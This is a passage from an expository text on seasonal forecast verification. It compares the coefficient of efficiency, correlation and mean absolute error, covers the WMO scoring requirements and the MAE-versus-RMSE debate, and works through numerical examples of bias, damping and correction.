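The first term, $r^2$, measures association and is the only one that can raise the score. The second is the square of the conditional bias, which is the difference between the correlation and the amplitude ratio. It measures whether the forecast anomalies are the right size for that correlation. The third is the mean bias in units of the observed standard deviation, squared.

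For the town, with $r=0.6$, $a=0.4$ and $b=-0.8$, the coefficient of efficiency is 0.36 − 0.04 − 0.64 = −0.32. Nearly all of the loss comes from the cold bias, and very little from the size of the anomalies. The correlation coefficient alone would have shown neither error, and Murphy regarded such omissions as "fundamental deficiencies".

The conditional bias, the second term, depends on what happens on average after a forecast of a given size. The regression line for predicting the observations from the forecasts has a slope of $r/a$. If the slope is 1, winters with a forecast anomaly of +1°C are on average 1°C milder than normal, and the term is zero. A slope below 1 means that the forecast anomalies are too large. With $r=0.3$ and forecast anomalies as large as the observed ones, winters with a forecast of +1°C are on average only 0.3°C milder than normal.

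The forecasts for the town have the less common fault of being too close to normal. The slope is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so winters there depart from normal, on average, one and a half times as far as the model predicts.

### Potential skill

Both penalties are squares, so CE can never exceed $r^2$, and it equals $r^2$ only when $a=r$ and $b=0$. Murphy and Epstein therefore interpreted the squared anomaly correlation as potential skill and the squared-error skill score as actual skill.

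The town can realise its potential with two corrections. Removing the mean bias raises CE to 0.32, the figure from the first section. Multiplying the forecast anomalies by 1.5 removes the conditional bias as well, and the anomalies become −0.3, −0.9, 0.0, +0.9 and +0.3°C. The squared errors then add up to 3.20, and CE is 1 − 3.20/5.00 = 0.36, exactly $r^2$. (These corrections use the same five winters that the score does, and a forecaster correcting the sixth would have to expect less.)

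The upper limit that $r^2$ places on CE ignores the sign of the correlation. Forecasts with a correlation of −0.6 also have an $r^2$ of 0.36, but their CE cannot rise above zero unless the sign of the forecast anomalies is reversed.

How far a forecast falls short of its potential depends strongly on $r$. If a forecast has no mean bias and its anomalies are as large as the observed ones ($a=1$), its CE is $2r-1$ and the shortfall is $(1-r)^2$.

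| Correlation $r$ | Potential skill $r^2$ | CE at full amplitude | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0.49 |

Murphy and Epstein found this pattern in real forecasts when they applied the decomposition to a small sample of maps from the American weather service's medium-range model, with lead times from one to ten days. They summed over the points of a map instead of over years, and added a term for the difference between the historical climatology and the sample average. Actual and potential skill were close up to about four days, but after that actual skill was considerably lower, mainly because of conditional bias. The model kept forecasting weather systems that it could no longer place correctly, and Murphy and Epstein described the loss as "the penalty associated with retaining meteorological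 features" that are not predictable.

Little of a season's anomaly is predictable, so seasonal forecast anomalies should vary less than the observed ones. For a skilful forecast, the best amplitude ratio is equal to the correlation, so a system with a correlation of 0.3 should issue anomalies with about 30% of the observed standard deviation. This reduction is called damping. With no skill, $r=0$ and CE is $-a^2-b^2$, so the best forecast is climatology.

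The WMO standard advises against using ordinary persistence as a reference for squared-error scores because it is too easy to beat. An ordinary persistence forecast carries the latest anomaly forward at full size, so $a$ is about 1. For the Niño 3.4 index, the standard offers damped persistence as an optional second reference. This forecast multiplies the latest anomaly by its correlation with the target season, so $a$ equals $r$. If the correlation is 0.4, ordinary persistence has a CE of −0.2 and damped persistence has a CE of 0.16.

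### The case for CE

Most people who read a forecast do not have the hindcasts needed to correct it. A gas supplier, for example, might buy less fuel when the forecast for the winter is 1°C above normal. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with the observations and their anomalies vary as much as the observed ones, their CE is −0.4, so the supplier's mean squared error is 40% larger than it would have been with the long-term average. The positive correlation does not help a supplier who does not know that the anomalies should be cut to less than a third of their size. CE measures the errors this reader would make, whatever their cause.

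The coefficient of efficiency (CE) also gives forecasters better incentives than the correlation does. If a centre doubles all its anomalies to make its outlooks more striking, its correlation stays the same, but its CE falls if the anomalies were already large enough. Forecasters get the highest expected CE by issuing anomalies exactly as large as the evidence supports.

A coefficient of efficiency above zero means that the forecasts had a smaller squared error than climatology over the years scored. We cannot conclude this from a correlation of 0.2 without also checking $a$ and $b$.

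This argument applies only if the score is for the forecast that people receive. According to the 2007 text of the WMO standard, most centres apply a simple correction for systematic errors before issuing their forecasts. Under the standard, however, the scores that centres exchange should preferably be calculated from the raw forecasts. A map of these scores may therefore show a large loss of skill from a cold bias that the centre had removed before anyone read the forecast. Raw scores are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to what a user of the issued outlook would have experienced.

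### The WMO standard and the correlation of 0.5

WMO's choice of the MSSS matters because it binds the centres that produce global seasonal forecasts. The 2007 text links Murphy's three terms to errors of phase, amplitude and overall bias, and explains that regional forecasters can use the terms to adjust or weight the forecasts they receive. According to its *Technical User Guide*, the Met Office follows the standard's recommended procedures to verify its seasonal forecasts.

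The standard includes a warning that a forecast with no overall bias and the same amplitude as the observations will not beat climatology unless its correlation exceeds approximately 0.5 (the third row of the table above, where CE reaches zero). The threshold is approximate because the standard's climatology leaves out the year being forecast, which makes that climatology slightly less accurate. With 24 winters, the break-even correlation falls to about 0.46.

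The threshold applies only at full amplitude. For an unbiased forecast in general, $2ra-a^2$ is positive whenever

$$a < 2r,$$

so the forecast beats climatology if its amplitude ratio is less than twice its correlation. At a correlation of 0.3 any amplitude ratio below 0.6 is enough, and the best is 0.3.

The current rules are in WMO's manual number 485, the *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System*. In its 2023 edition, updated in 2024, WMO (2023) still requires the score. Each Global Producing Centre, as WMO calls the designated centres, must calculate it for the ensemble mean of its hindcasts, with climatology as the reference. The requirements differ by level:

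| What the centre verifies | Mandatory score for the ensemble mean |
|---|---|
| Temperature and rainfall, pooled over the tropics and over each hemisphere outside them | MSSS |
| Monthly Niño 3.4 index, one to five months ahead | MSSS and its three terms |
| Temperature and rainfall at each point of a 2.5° grid | MSSS and its three terms |

Probability forecasts have their own mandatory scores. Correlation is not listed as a separate score, but it is reported as one of the three terms.

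Centres must use a hindcast period of at least 15 years, and as long as possible. The manual strongly recommends publishing error bars but does not require it. This is lenient for so short a record, because with 15 independent years and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.8. For a forecast at full amplitude, CE could then be anywhere from about −1.0 to 0.6. A centre could meet every mandatory requirement and still be unable to tell whether its forecasts beat climatology at a given grid point.

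### Weak forecasts that fail

The main objection to CE is that a forecast containing real information can still score below zero. By Murphy's decomposition, CE is positive only if $r^2$ exceeds the two penalties together. At the correlation of 0.89 that Stockdale and colleagues reported for Niño 3.4, the penalties can total 0.79 before the forecast does worse than climatology. At a correlation of 0.3 the limit is 0.09, which a mean bias of 0.3 standard deviations reaches by itself. CE therefore allows the least error in places such as northern Europe, where the signal is weak and any information would be welcome.

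Mason makes this argument about probability scores, which combine several attributes in a similar way. In his view, they set an arbitrary limit on how badly calibrated a forecast may be for a given amount of information. He extends his example of five forecasts of 80% and five of 20%, which had a skill score of −0.12. If the same forecasts are toned down to 60% and 40%, the skill rises to 0.04, although they separate wet years from dry ones no better than before. A third set, also with 60% and 40% but always on the correct side, has a skill of 0.36. A reader cannot tell from the scores alone that the first improvement came from better calibration and the second from better information.

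CE has the same ambiguity. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) point out in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* that many combinations of the three terms give the same total. A forecast with $r=a=0.3$ and no mean bias has a CE of 0.09, which no simple correction can improve. A forecast with $r=a=0.6$ and a mean bias of 0.52 standard deviations has the same CE, but removing the bias would raise it to 0.36.

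Mason would measure the attributes separately, but he allows that the difficulty arises only when a combined score is calculated in isolation, and that a decomposition can be informative. For CE, the two positions therefore differ little. Publishing $r$, $a$ and $b$ beside the total measures the attributes separately, and WMO requires this for the Niño 3.4 index and at every grid point. The objection still applies to the pooled regional scores, for which the manual requires only the total. A negative score for rainfall over the whole northern hemisphere outside the tropics could come from a lack of information, exaggerated anomalies or a model that is too wet.

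The remaining dispute is over which score should come first. Mason's minimum requirement is the right test of whether a model is worth correcting. CE is the better test of whether to act on an uncorrected forecast, because a weak forecast with a large bias misleads anyone who uses it without correction.

### Hydrologists' complaint and the Kling–Gupta efficiency

Hydrologists object to a different property of CE. They often fit a model by adjusting its parameters to maximise CE, which is highest when $a=r$. Since $r$ is always below 1 in practice, Gupta and colleagues warn that this procedure favours models that simulate too little variation in river flow, with floods that are too small and low flows that are too high. In one of their examples, which used five years of daily flow in the Austrian river Pitten, the fitted model had a correlation of 0.86 and an amplitude ratio of 0.90, close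 to the predicted equality.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish two regression lines. The line for predicting the observations from the simulations had a slope of 0.96, so a given simulated flow was nearly right on average. The line in the other direction had a slope of 0.77, so the simulations captured only about three quarters of an observed departure from the mean. They consider the first line suitable for forecasts under normal conditions, and the second relevant to the question "If a flood occurs, can we forecast (simulate) it?"

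For seasonal forecasts the second slope, which equals $ra$, can be very small. With a correlation of 0.3 and ideal damping, it is 0.09. Before a winter two standard deviations colder than normal, the forecast is then on average only 0.18 standard deviations below normal. Such a system will almost never predict a severe winter. This fairly reflects its skill, but the ensemble mean will disappoint anyone who wants warning of severe winters.

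As an alternative, Gupta and colleagues proposed the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which gives the same ingredients different weights:

$$\mathrm{KGE} = 1-\sqrt{(r-1)^2+(a-1)^2+(\beta-1)^2}, \qquad \beta=\frac{\bar f}{\bar o}.$$

It measures the distance from a perfect forecast, for which all three quantities are 1. The best amplitude ratio is now 1 instead of $r$, and the highest possible score is $r$ instead of $r^2$.

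Damping a forecast can lower its Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) while raising its coefficient of efficiency (CE). An unbiased forecast with a correlation of 0.3 has a KGE of 0.30 and a CE of −0.40 at full amplitude. After ideal damping, its KGE drops to 0.01 and its CE rises to 0.09. A hydrologist who needs a simulated river with realistic floods may well prefer the KGE ranking, but someone who must plan for next winter from a single number should prefer the CE ranking, because the damped forecast has the smaller squared error.

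A KGE of zero is also not the score of climatology. A forecast of the observed mean every year has $a=0$ and $\beta=1$, and if its undefined correlation counts as zero, its KGE is $1-\sqrt2$, or −0.41. A KGE of −0.2 can therefore look like failure even though it is above climatology's score.

The ratio of means is also a problem for temperature. It makes sense for river flow and rainfall, which have a true zero, but in a town whose winters average 0.1°C, a cold bias of 0.8°C makes $\beta$ equal to −7. With the same correlation and amplitude ratio as the invented town, the forecasts would have a KGE of about −7.0 in degrees Celsius and +0.28 in kelvin. CE compares the mean bias with the year-to-year variability, so it is the same in either unit.

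## Mean absolute error: the case for reporting the typical size of the miss

The mean absolute error (MAE) measures how far forecasts usually fall from the truth, in degrees, which neither the correlation nor the coefficient of efficiency (CE) does. Somebody budgeting for a winter's heating may want to know only that, and may not care what share of the variance a forecast explains.

### Formula, units and reference

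$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|f_i-o_i|$$

MAE takes the absolute value of each error, so a forecast 1°C too warm and another 1°C too cold count as two misses of 1°C. They would cancel in the mean bias. The invented town's raw forecasts have an MAE of 1.0°C.

Mean absolute error (MAE) by itself measures accuracy, not skill. It has units, so an MAE in millimetres of rain is not comparable with one in degrees. It also grows with the variability of the local climate.

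| Place | Observed standard deviation (°C) | MAE of forecasts (°C) | MAE of climatology (°C) | Standardised MAE | MAE skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian town | 3.0 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 0.70 | +0.13 |
| Tropical island | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | −0.25 |

The island's forecasts have one-seventh the raw MAE of the Siberian ones, but are worse than climatology. Comparing raw MAE between seasons can mislead in the same way. Northern winters vary more than northern summers, so an equally skilful system will usually have a larger MAE in winter.

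The last two columns show two ways round this. One is the standardised MAE, which is the MAE divided by the observed standard deviation. It has no units, and for climatology it is about 0.8 wherever seasonal values are normally distributed. The other is the skill score, $1-\mathrm{MAE}_f/\mathrm{MAE}_r$, where $f$ stands for the forecasts and $r$ for the reference, here climatology.

### The case for absolute error

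Geographers at the University of Delaware have argued for twenty years that MAE should replace the root-mean-square error (RMSE). In *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, Willmott and Matsuura (2005) call MAE the more natural measure of average error. They object that RMSE depends on how much the error sizes vary and on the number of errors, as well as on their average size. In one of their examples, sets of four errors all have an MAE of 2.0, but their RMSE ranges from 2.0 for four errors of 2 to 4.0 for three perfect forecasts and one error of 8.

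In general the RMSE lies between the MAE and $\sqrt n$ times the MAE, so over 36 hindcasts it could in principle be six times as large. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a 2017 conference abstract on ocean forecasts, gives the exact relation:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 = \mathrm{MAE}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(|e|),$$

where $|e|$ is the size of an error and Var its variance. For the town's raw forecasts this is 1.32 = 1.00 + 0.32. The two measures are equal only when every miss is the same size.

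The choice between MAE and RMSE matters most when the forecast for one year is badly wrong. Suppose system A misses by 1.2°C in each of 24 winters, while system B misses by 1.0°C in 23 of them and by 5.0°C in the other. B has the lower MAE (1.17 against 1.20°C) but the higher RMSE (1.41 against 1.20°C), because its one bad winter accounts for 18% of its total absolute error and 52% of its total squared error. Seasonal records are short and a single El Niño year can dominate them, so a ranking by squared error may depend on one or two events, as the correlation at Kalbarri depended on three wet summers. A ranking by MAE is less sensitive to such events, but they still affect it.

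Whether B is the better system depends on what the bad winter costs. If a miss of 5°C costs a gas supplier five times as much as a miss of 1°C, MAE measures the loss correctly. If large misses cause shortages and the cost grows much faster than the size of the miss, squared error gives a closer measure of the loss.

The Delaware group makes its strongest claim in Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017), in the *Eos* article *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*. They estimated monthly rainfall at South American stations from neighbouring stations over five years, and compared the RMSE with the MAE at each station. The RMSE exceeded the MAE by widely varying amounts, and the gap was often largest near the equator, where rainfall is heavier and more variable. They conclude that scientists should stop reporting RMSE as an average error, because it "erratically" overestimates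 the true average error. But the RMSE is an overestimate only if a reader takes it for the average error. Some readers do, which is a good reason to report the MAE but a weaker reason to drop the RMSE.

### The reply

Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, reply that Willmott and Matsuura had shown only that the two measures differ. Two sets of forecasts can also have the same RMSE but different MAEs. Four misses of 4 and a single miss of 8 among four forecasts both give an RMSE of 4, but their MAEs are 4 and 2.

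Chai and Draxler also rebut a more technical charge, that measures built on squares break the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. With distances of 2, 3 and 4, the direct 4 is shorter than 2 + 3, but after squaring, 16 is more than 4 + 9. They prove that the mean squared error (MSE) breaks the rule but its square root obeys it. This matters little for seasonal forecasts, since nobody uses the coefficient of efficiency (CE) as a distance.

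Chai and Draxler's practical arguments are stronger. Model developers often tune a model by following the slope of its error, and the absolute value has no slope at zero, where its graph has a corner. Squared error also separates models more sharply when they differ in a few large misses. Chai and Draxler respond to concerns about outliers by arguing that a normal distribution already allows for some large errors, and that discarding values several orders of magnitude larger than the rest may be justifiable. They do not claim that RMSE is superior, and they recommend reporting several measures.

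Squared error also had the advantage that Murphy's decomposition splits it into parts with a clear meaning. Robeson and Willmott (2023) offer an equivalent for MAE in *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components*. They divide each year's absolute error among bias, proportionality (forecasts that vary too little or too much with the observations) and scatter, according to the size of each in that year. For a tree-ring reconstruction of Upper Colorado River flow, they found an MAE of 2.12 billion cubic metres a year, of which 4% was bias, 34% proportionality and 62% scatter.

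These parts add up to the MAE by construction, but they do not show how much the MAE would fall after a correction. In the invented town, the method assigns 0.51°C to bias, but removing the bias lowers the MAE by 0.44°C. The proportionality part suits seasonal forecasts badly because it comes from regressing the forecasts on the observations. Even a perfectly damped forecast with a correlation of 0.3 has a regression slope of only 0.09, so the method would count its appropriate damping as a systematic error.

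### Where the two measures agree

For errors that follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average absolute error is

$$2\int_0^\infty \frac{e}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)de = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80\,\sigma.$$

The RMSE of such errors is $\sigma$, so the MAE is always about 0.8 times the RMSE. The system with the smaller RMSE therefore also has the smaller MAE, which removes much of the dispute over which measure to use.

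If the errors of both forecast and climatology are normal with zero mean, each MAE is about 0.8 times the root mean square error. That factor cancels in a skill score, so the MAE skill score equals $1-\sqrt{1-\mathrm{CE}}$, the root mean square skill score of the WMO standard. In a town where winter mean temperature has a standard deviation of 1.5°C, climatology has a typical miss of 1.20°C. An unbiased, perfectly damped forecast with a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to 1.14°C, and one with a correlation of 0.6 reduces it to 0.96°C. Few readers would guess from the correlation how small these gains are, which is a strong practical reason to publish the MAE next to it.

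Chai and Draxler checked the factor by drawing random errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In large samples the MAE settled at 0.80. In five samples of only ten errors each, the MAE ranged from 0.65 to 0.89 and the RMSE from 0.81 to 1.10, and the two measures ranked the samples differently. One sample had an RMSE of 0.95 and an MAE of 0.84, while another had a higher RMSE, 1.01, but a lower MAE, 0.78. They add that model evaluators often have hundreds of observations. Seasonal forecasters do not, and with a few dozen winters the two measures can rank forecasts differently by chance alone.

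MAE and RMSE give systematically different results when the errors are skewed or heavy-tailed, meaning that very large misses are more common than under a normal distribution. The RMSE is 1.25 times the MAE for normal errors and 1.41 times the MAE for errors with a Laplace distribution, which is heavy-tailed. In an earlier comparison of modelled nitrogen dioxide with satellite data, Chai and his co-authors found ratios between 1.63 and 2.29. Temperature averaged over three months is usually close to normal, but seasonal rainfall in a dry climate is not, so the choice of measure there can determine which forecast scores better.

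Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that statisticians settled the matter long ago. Suppose the errors are independent and all come from the same distribution. The logarithm of the probability of observing the whole set is then, apart from terms that do not involve the errors,

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum e_i^2 \;\;\text{(normal)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad -\frac{1}{b}\sum |e_i| \;\;\text{(Laplace)},$$

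where $b$ sets the width of the Laplace distribution. The model most likely to have produced the data is therefore the one with the smallest squared error if the errors are normal, and the one with the smallest absolute error if they are Laplacian. Hodson traces the argument back to the eighteenth century. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher proved that squared error was best for normal errors, but he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote that absolute error often did better in practice, because real observations include outliers.

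By this standard each side was partly right. Hodson agrees with Chai and Draxler that RMSE suits normally distributed errors, but corrects their remark that MAE suits uniformly distributed ones. He agrees with Willmott and Matsuura that MAE is more robust to outliers, but adds that better robust measures exist. He thinks reporting both RMSE and MAE is unnecessary and potentially confusing when the evidence strongly favours one error distribution. A few dozen winters seldom provide such evidence, and the ratio of RMSE to MAE is informative, so seasonal forecasters have good reason to report both.

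Hodson's argument identifies the most probable model. It leaves open which single number a forecaster should issue when the possible outcomes are lopsided.

### The median and the mean

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, considers a forecaster who has a probability distribution in mind and must reduce it to one value. If the forecaster raises that value slightly, the absolute error grows by the same amount for every outcome below the forecast and shrinks by that amount for every outcome above it. The expected absolute error is therefore smallest at the median, where the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side. Squared error changes roughly in proportion to each outcome's distance from the forecast, so its expected value is smallest at the mean, where the probability-weighted distances above and below are equal. Gneiting calls absolute error consistent for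 the median and squared error consistent for the mean.

The mean and median are equal in a symmetrical distribution, but they can be far apart for rainfall in a dry climate. If a desert town gets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 mm of rain in five successive seasons, the median is 0 and the mean is 2 mm.

| Forecast issued every season | Misses (mm) | MAE (mm) | Sum of squared errors (mm²) | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
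| 0 mm (the median) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2.0 | 100 | −0.25 |
| 2 mm (the mean) | 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 | 3.2 | 80 | 0 |

The CE column uses the observed sum of squares about the mean, which is 4 × 4 + 64 = 80. The median scores better on MAE and the mean scores better on CE, although neither forecast contains any information about which season will be wet. The median (zero) is more useful to a resident who wants to know what an ordinary season looks like. The mean is more useful to somebody filling a reservoir, because five forecasts of 2 mm add up to the 10 mm that fell.

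In the same example, forecasting no rain every season has an MAE skill score of 1 − 2.0/3.2 = +0.38 when the reference is the mean, so a forecast that never changes appears to have skill. When the reference is the median, the same forecast correctly scores zero. An MAE skill score for rainfall therefore needs the climatological median as its reference.

Gneiting uses a simulated asset price with strongly skewed daily values to show how badly mean absolute error can mislead when it is used to score forecasts of the mean. A "statistician" who knows the process generating the prices always forecasts the true mean, while a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist has the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, but the statistician has the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. If the statistician forecasts the median instead, the mean absolute error falls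 to 0.86. The statistician's first result was worse because mean absolute error is minimised by forecasting the median, not because of a fault in the measure or the forecaster.

Meteorologists mostly use squared error. Gneiting counted 109 papers that scored single-value forecasts in the 2008 volumes of four meteorological journals. Of these, 98 used squared error (or its root) and 19 used absolute error. Absolute error was more common than squared error in three of the four business surveys he cites.

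### Naming the target before scoring

Gneiting recommends that evaluators tell forecasters in advance either which measure they will use or which quantity, such as the mean, to forecast. An evaluator who specifies a quantity then uses a measure that is consistent for it.

*The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Australian Bureau of Meteorology issued hourly wind forecasts for years without defining what the number meant. The automated system aimed for the median wind at each hour, while the bureau's meteorologists aimed closer to the strongest sustained wind within the hour, which was more useful for warnings. After verification charts revealed the difference, the bureau defined two products, the expected wind on the hour and the expected peak around it. It judged them mainly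 by squared error, which suits forecasts of an expected value. The bureau then used a simple linear relation between the two quantities to produce test forecasts of the peak for spring 2019. These clearly beat both the official and the old automated forecasts at every lead time.

Even for CE, the best forecast differs slightly from the plain mean. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, study the usual practice of averaging the score over many series, such as records from different rivers. CE divides each squared error by the variance of the observations, so possible outcomes with little variation count for more, and the best forecast is a mean weighted towards them. The difference vanishes for certain symmetrical distributions and, under conditions set out in the paper, as the series grow longer. It could matter for rainfall over a few dozen seasons.

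Solar power forecasts show the conflict between the two targets on a large scale. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, used 32,400 sets of day-ahead forecasts for solar panels. Each set covered a full year in 15-minute steps and came from a different chain of models for converting weather forecasts into power output. No set was best on both MAE and RMSE, and among the best compromises, a lower error on one measure meant a higher error on the other.

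They also computed an RMSE skill score against a blend of climatology and persistence. The set with the lowest RMSE scored 36.13% and the set with the lowest MAE scored 33.65%. Since the worst of all the sets scored 27.26%, the gap looks substantial. Mayer and Yang then asked what each set would score after a linear correction that minimised its squared error. This potential skill depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between forecasts and observations and the correlation $\gamma$ between the observations and their own earlier values:

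$$1-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\gamma^2}}.$$

The two sets now scored 36.42% and 36.07%. Most of the earlier difference came from calibration to different targets, and very little from the information in the forecasts.

Forecasts tuned to squared error vary less than the observations, while those tuned to absolute error come closer to the observed variance. The choice also affects machine-learned weather models. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) retrained GraphCast on absolute instead of squared error, which made its forecasts moderately sharper at scales of about 250 to 1,250 km.

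Mayer and Yang recommend the potential score for any forecast tuned to something other than squared error. They acknowledge that heavily biased forecasts can score well on it, a weakness it shares with the correlation it is based on. Replacing RMSE with MAE in an ordinary skill score is not enough either, because the usual reference is tuned to squared error. A fair MAE skill score also needs a reference tuned to absolute error, such as the median in the desert town example.

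For seasonal forecasts, WMO requires the ensemble mean to be scored with a squared-error score, which passes Gneiting's test. Scoring the ensemble mean of rainfall by MAE does not pass, and in a dry region the ensemble mean could score worse than a constant forecast of the median.

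## How bias and variance change each score, and whether correctable errors should count

The three measures differ mainly in how they respond to two faults, a wrong average and anomalies of the wrong size. Varying one fault at a time in an otherwise identical forecast shows how much each score changes.

### Five forecasts, three scores

Suppose the observed seasonal values have a standard deviation of 1, so that errors are in units of the local year-to-year variability. The errors are normally distributed, and the record is long enough that chance has a negligible effect on the scores. Four forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the observations and differ only in the amplitude ratio $a$ and the mean bias $b$. A fifth forecast is climatology.

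| Forecast | $a$ | $b$ | ACC | CE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Full size | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Exaggerated | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.06 |
| Damped but biased | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Climatology | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0.80 |

The CE column follows from $\mathrm{CE}=2ra-a^2-b^2$. With $r=0.5$, CE is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the damped forecast, 1 − 1 = 0 at full size and 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75 for the exaggerated one. For the biased forecast, the $b^2$ term lowers CE from 0.25 to 0.

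For the MAE we need the standard deviation of the errors,

$$\sigma_e=\sqrt{1+a^2-2ra},$$

which is 0.87, 1.00 and 1.32 for the three unbiased forecasts. Multiplying by 0.80, the ratio of MAE to RMSE for normal errors, gives 0.69, 0.80 and 1.06. The errors of the biased forecast are centred on 0.5 instead of zero, and their average size is

$$\sigma_e\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-b^2/2\sigma_e^2}+b\,\bigl[1-2\Phi(-b/\sigma_e)\bigr],$$

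where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma_e=0.87$ the two terms are 0.585 and 0.218, which add up to 0.80.

The first four forecasts are equally good by correlation. The full-size forecast and the biased one are no better than climatology by CE and MAE, although both contain information that climatology lacks. A simple correction would raise the CE of either one to 0.25, but no correction can improve a forecast that is the same every year.

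### How each score responds to bias and to variance

A mean bias $b$ has no effect on the correlation. It lowers CE by $b^2$, whatever the other errors are. Its effect on the MAE depends on the scatter, because a small offset matters less when the random errors are large. A bias of 0.5 adds 0.11 to the MAE of the damped forecast but only 0.07 to that of the exaggerated one. Small biases barely raise the MAE, while large ones raise it almost one for one. With a bias of 3, the damped forecast has an MAE of 3.0 and a CE of −8.75.

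Rearranging Murphy's decomposition shows the effect of variance. Without the mean bias, the errors have a variance of

$$\sigma_e^2=(a-r)^2+(1-r^2).$$

The first term is the squared conditional bias, which is zero when $a=r$. Rescaling cannot reduce the second term, which is 0.75 in this example. Halving the anomalies of a full-size forecast therefore lowers the squared error from 1.00 to 0.75. If the errors are normal, the MAE is also lowest when $a=r$, because it always rises with $\sigma_e$.

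| Measure | Response to mean bias | Response to forecast variance |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | None | None |
| CE | Falls by $b^2$ | Best at $a=r$, then falls without limit |
| MAE | Rises slowly, then one for one | Best at $a=r$ if errors are normal |

Climate models show the same contrast. Richter, Doi and colleagues (2017), in *On the link between mean state biases and prediction skill*, examined eleven atmospheric models run with the observed sea-surface temperatures of 1979–2008, roughly like forecasting with perfect knowledge of the ocean. They compared these with runs in which the sea was about 4°C or more warmer, in a pattern typical of global warming. For rainfall in the Niño 3.4 region, the correlation between the models' average and the observations fell by at most 0.1, which was not statistically significant. But the RMSE of the rainfall anomalies roughly tripled, because the warmer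 sea made the simulated rainfall vary far more.

Rainfall cannot be negative, so places with more rain on average usually have more variable rain, and a model that is too wet tends to exaggerate its anomalies. Across the individual models, Richter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between the mean rainfall bias in the Niño 3.4 region and the RMSE of the anomalies. Subtracting the mean bias therefore recovers only part of the CE that a model loses by being too wet.

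### What a damped forecast loses

Damping improves CE and MAE because forecasts of large anomalies usually overshoot at these correlations. When the full-size forecast is 1.5 standard deviations above normal, the observed season is on average only 0.75 above, which is the value the damped forecast gives.

Damping almost eliminates large anomalies from the forecasts. In the example, about one observed season in 15 is more than 1.5 standard deviations above normal. The damped forecast goes that high about once in 740 years. The full-size forecast exceeds that threshold as often as the observations do and catches about 27% of those extreme seasons, but nearly three in four of its warnings are false.

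A damped forecast still contains the same information, however. A damped forecast above 0.75 picks out the same years as a full-size forecast above 1.5, so a user who knows the scale can act on the lower threshold. A centre can also publish probabilities. After a damped forecast of +1, the chance of a season above +1.5 is 28%, compared with 7% in an ordinary year. Damping misleads readers who see only the single number and still wait for it to pass 1.5.

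Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, compared nine dynamical models, which simulate the ocean and atmosphere, with a simple linear regression that predicts Niño 3.4 from its value on the starting date. At a lead of three months, with corrections that a real forecaster could have made, the models came closer to the observations than the regression about half the time or somewhat less. But before the 2010 El Niño, the regression's forecasts stayed even closer to normal than the models' did. Risbey and colleagues point out that linear regression minimises the distance to the observations, which may favour it on any score based on distance.

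A model's error score can also improve because the model loses variability that it should have kept. In another experiment, Richter and colleagues gave an atmospheric model a tropical Pacific with the typical errors of its own ocean component. The RMSE of Niño 3.4 rainfall improved significantly in April and October because the rainfall varied less. Farther east, the model missed the exceptional spring rains of 1983 and 1998, which followed very strong El Niños, and the correlation there dropped from 0.95 to 0.55. A lower error can therefore result from sensible damping or from a model no longer responding to El Niño, and only the correlation distinguishes the two.

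### Mean correction, quantile mapping and regression

Forecast centres can repair much of this afterwards, using hindcasts. The simplest method, mean correction, shifts every forecast by the difference between the two averages:

$$f^*=f-\bar f+\bar o.$$

This sets $b$ to zero and leaves $a$ as it was.

Quantile mapping replaces each forecast by the observed value of the same rank. If a forecast is wetter than 90% of the model's hindcasts, the corrected forecast is the amount that 90% of observed seasons stay below. The corrected forecasts then have the same distribution as the observations, including any skewness. For normally distributed values the method reduces to

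$$f^*=\bar o+\frac{s_o}{s_f}(f-\bar f),$$

so the amplitude ratio becomes 1 whatever the correlation.

Regression fits a straight line for predicting the observations from the hindcasts. The corrected forecast is

$$f^*=\bar o+r\,\frac{s_o}{s_f}(f-\bar f).$$

This formula differs from the one for quantile mapping only by the factor $r$, which sets the amplitude ratio equal to the correlation. When the correlation is zero, the formula shrinks the forecasts to climatology. Weather forecasters call this technique model output statistics.

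The following table applies the three methods to the biased forecast from the first table and to an exaggerated forecast with the same bias. Both forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 before and after every correction.

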